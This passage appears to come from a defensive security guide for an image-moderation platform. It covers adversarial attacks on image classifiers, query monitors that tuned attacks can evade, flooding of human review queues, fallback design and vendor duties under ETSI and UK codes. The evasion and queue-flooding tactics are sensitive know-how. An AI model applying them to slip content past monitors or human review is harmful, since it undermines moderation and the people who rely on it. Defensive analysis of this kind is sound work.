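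More recently, *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) tested a layered defence against attackers without access to gradients. It combined adversarial training with a monitor that compares queries. The monitor maps each query to a point, so that similar pictures lie close together, and draws a sphere around the last query it flagged as adversarial. If a new query falls inside the sphere, the service returns the classifier's second-ranked label instead of rejecting the picture. This gives the attacker less information than a rejection would.

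Of the two attack methods, one searches at random and the other estimates gradients from labels. The attackers could tune both by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different settings and keeps those that earn the most reward. The monitor could learn the size of its sphere in the same way. The table gives the share of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 that succeeded within 5,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 3, six times the usual budget.

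| Monitor and attacker | Ordinary classifier, random search | Ordinary classifier, gradient estimates | Hardened classifier, random search | Hardened classifier, gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, tuned attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed monitor, standard attack | 0% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Fixed monitor, tuned attack | 93% | 85% | 81% | 86% |
| Both learning, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% | 1% | 12% |

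Against a fixed monitor and a tuned attack, hardening the classifier helped a little in one case and not at all in the other. Hardening seems to have helped more when the monitor kept learning, but the gap between 23% and 12% is uncertain because each figure comes from 100 attacks. The monitor's own learning mattered far more than hardening, which favours a defender with a fixed classifier, who can still retrain the monitor.

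The same team's tuned attacks also beat Blacklight on 98% and 78% of attempts with an ordinary classifier, although Blacklight's designers had found no attack that defeated it with its secret pattern switched on. The platform should therefore expect its monitoring to work mainly against attackers who have not adapted.

The learning monitor would not transfer directly to the platform. In the test, half of all queries came from an attacker, and only one attack ran at a time. Returning the classifier's second-choice label could also mean publishing a picture it had judged violent, so the platform could mislead attackers only by blocking pictures. The computing time is manageable, at about 8 milliseconds per response on a desktop processor, or just over two hours for a million small pictures.

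Checking a picture's caption along with the picture would add another layer of defence. Vassilev and colleagues warn that combining kinds of data does not by itself make a model more robust, and that researchers have built attacks which alter several kinds at once.

Layers are most useful when they block different routes of attack. For example, monitoring can block searches, while a majority vote can block small changes prepared on a substitute model. The vote's proven guarantee still holds if the other layers only reject inputs, because any label the system returns still comes from the vote. Fenaux and colleagues add that mixing several defences and hiding which one is in use can make attacks from substitute models less effective.

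### What happens to a rejected input

A system fails open if it lets inputs through when a check cannot run, and fails closed if it holds them back. The choice matters most when an attacker can cause the failure.

Eleven reviewers working eight-hour shifts can judge 10,560 images a day at 30 seconds each. The platform's detector sends them 10,094 a day, leaving room for 466 more. If an attacker uploads 2,000 harmless pictures a day that set off the detector, the backlog grows by about 1,534 a day and reaches a full day's work within a week. A platform that fails open would then publish adversarial pictures unreviewed, while one that fails closed would keep honest users waiting for more than a day.

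The platform could limit each account to five places in the queue per day and hold back anything above that. The attacker would then need 400 accounts to send the same 2,000 pictures, while most honest users would never reach the limit. The platform could also fail closed for suspected violence and open for suspected spam, where a mistake does less harm.

Evidence on real review queues is limited. Vassilev and colleagues describe a phishing detector that passed uncertain pages to security analysts. About one in 46 of those pages was adversarial, a higher share than on the platform, where one in 106 rejected images would be. The case does not show how many pages an analyst can judge in a day or how often a tired analyst is wrong.

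Reviewers also learn nothing about attacks that the detector accepts. If it misses 5 of the day's 100 attacks, those 5 are among nearly 990,000 accepted images, and reviewers who checked 1,000 of these at random each day would find one about every 200 days. Users are likely to report them sooner.

At a face-recognition gate, the usual fallback is a second factor, such as a pass card. If the card alone opens the gate after the face check fails, the gate is only as secure as the card, because attackers can fail the check on purpose, for example by wearing a mask. Requiring both the card and a guard's check would be safer. A second factor is also weak if the attacker can forge it. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man got fake driver's licences past the identity service ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

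A car's fallback is to slow down or stop safely. If the car reads 1,000 signs a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 1%, false alarms will trigger this fallback about ten times a day, and an attacker can use a sticker to trigger it at a chosen place. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, so the car needs to check another source of information, such as a map, before it brakes hard.

### Duties that a buyer can point to

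A platform can sometimes use a contract to obtain what it lacks technically. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system, from system operators, who deploy one. In the running example, the vendor is the developer and the platform is the system operator. ETSI, a European standards body, built on the code in its own standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

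The table follows ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). "Must" marks a requirement of the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Subject | Developer | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Must design the system to withstand them | Must do the same |
| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Must tell the operator | Must tell its users |
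| Testing | Must test before release and should share the findings | Must test before deployment, with the developer's support |
| Attacks through an online interface | Must limit them, for example by capping the rate of queries | Must review its own access controls |
| Security patches | Must supply them "where possible" and plan for cases where it cannot | Must pass them on to users |
| New versions | Should retest after a major update and offer preview access | Must tell users before updating |
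| Monitoring | Should track the model's performance | Must log system and user actions, and should analyse the logs |

The UK government divides design, testing and interface duties in nearly the same way. The law firm Ashurst says the code also urges developers to supply patches when needed. A firm that sells models without developing or deploying them is probably outside the code's scope, so a platform that buys from a reseller should check who takes on the developer's duties.

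The words "where possible" give a vendor wide discretion. But ETSI also requires a plan for security risks when no update is available. A defender with a fixed model is in that situation, and a filter or monitor could be part of the plan. When human oversight is a safeguard, the developer, the operator or both must build and verify technical measures to support it, so a review queue that anyone can flood would be hard to justify. A platform that adds its own denoiser may count as a developer as well as an operator, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a system.

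### Regaining access

The standard does not entitle an operator to weights, training data or fine-tuning. A platform that wants more control has to negotiate for it, ideally before it signs. Useful terms would include:

1. A robustness test by independent testers, with a stated perturbation budget, adaptive attacks, and pictures that somebody has cropped or blurred. The testers should prepare attacks on both ordinary and hardened substitutes, because Fenaux and colleagues found that using ordinary ones alone can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.
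2. Permission to attack the service from a test account, which the vendor's own monitoring might otherwise block.
3. A deadline for responding to a reported attack, and access to the old and new versions side by side before a switch.
4. Notice if the vendor starts altering its scores.
5. A warning when an upload closely resembles another customer's queries.
6. The right to train an add-on, and to use the classifier's answers to train a replacement.

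The warning about other customers' queries would expose a search that an attacker ran through a separate account with the vendor. When the platform forwards the finished picture for classification, the vendor has both the picture and the queries that produced it. A vendor that already keeps fingerprints could compare the two with little extra work, but only if the model runs on the vendor's own servers.

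If the vendor refuses, the platform can still replace the classifier gradually. It could harden its own model, run it beside the vendor's, and send an upload to reviewers whenever the two disagree. An attacker would then have to fool both models.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. The ordinary model labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and the best hardened one 93.68%, so they disagree on between 1.10% and 11.54% of pictures. At those rates, the platform would need 11,000 to 115,400 reviews a day, or 12 to about 120 reviewers. Known attacks within 8/255 fool the hardened model on at most 26.29% of pictures, so on the rest an attack would either fail or reach a reviewer. The platform could measure the real rate of disagreement on a single day's uploads. If the reviewers mostly sided with the hardened model, the platform would have good grounds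 for dropping the old one.
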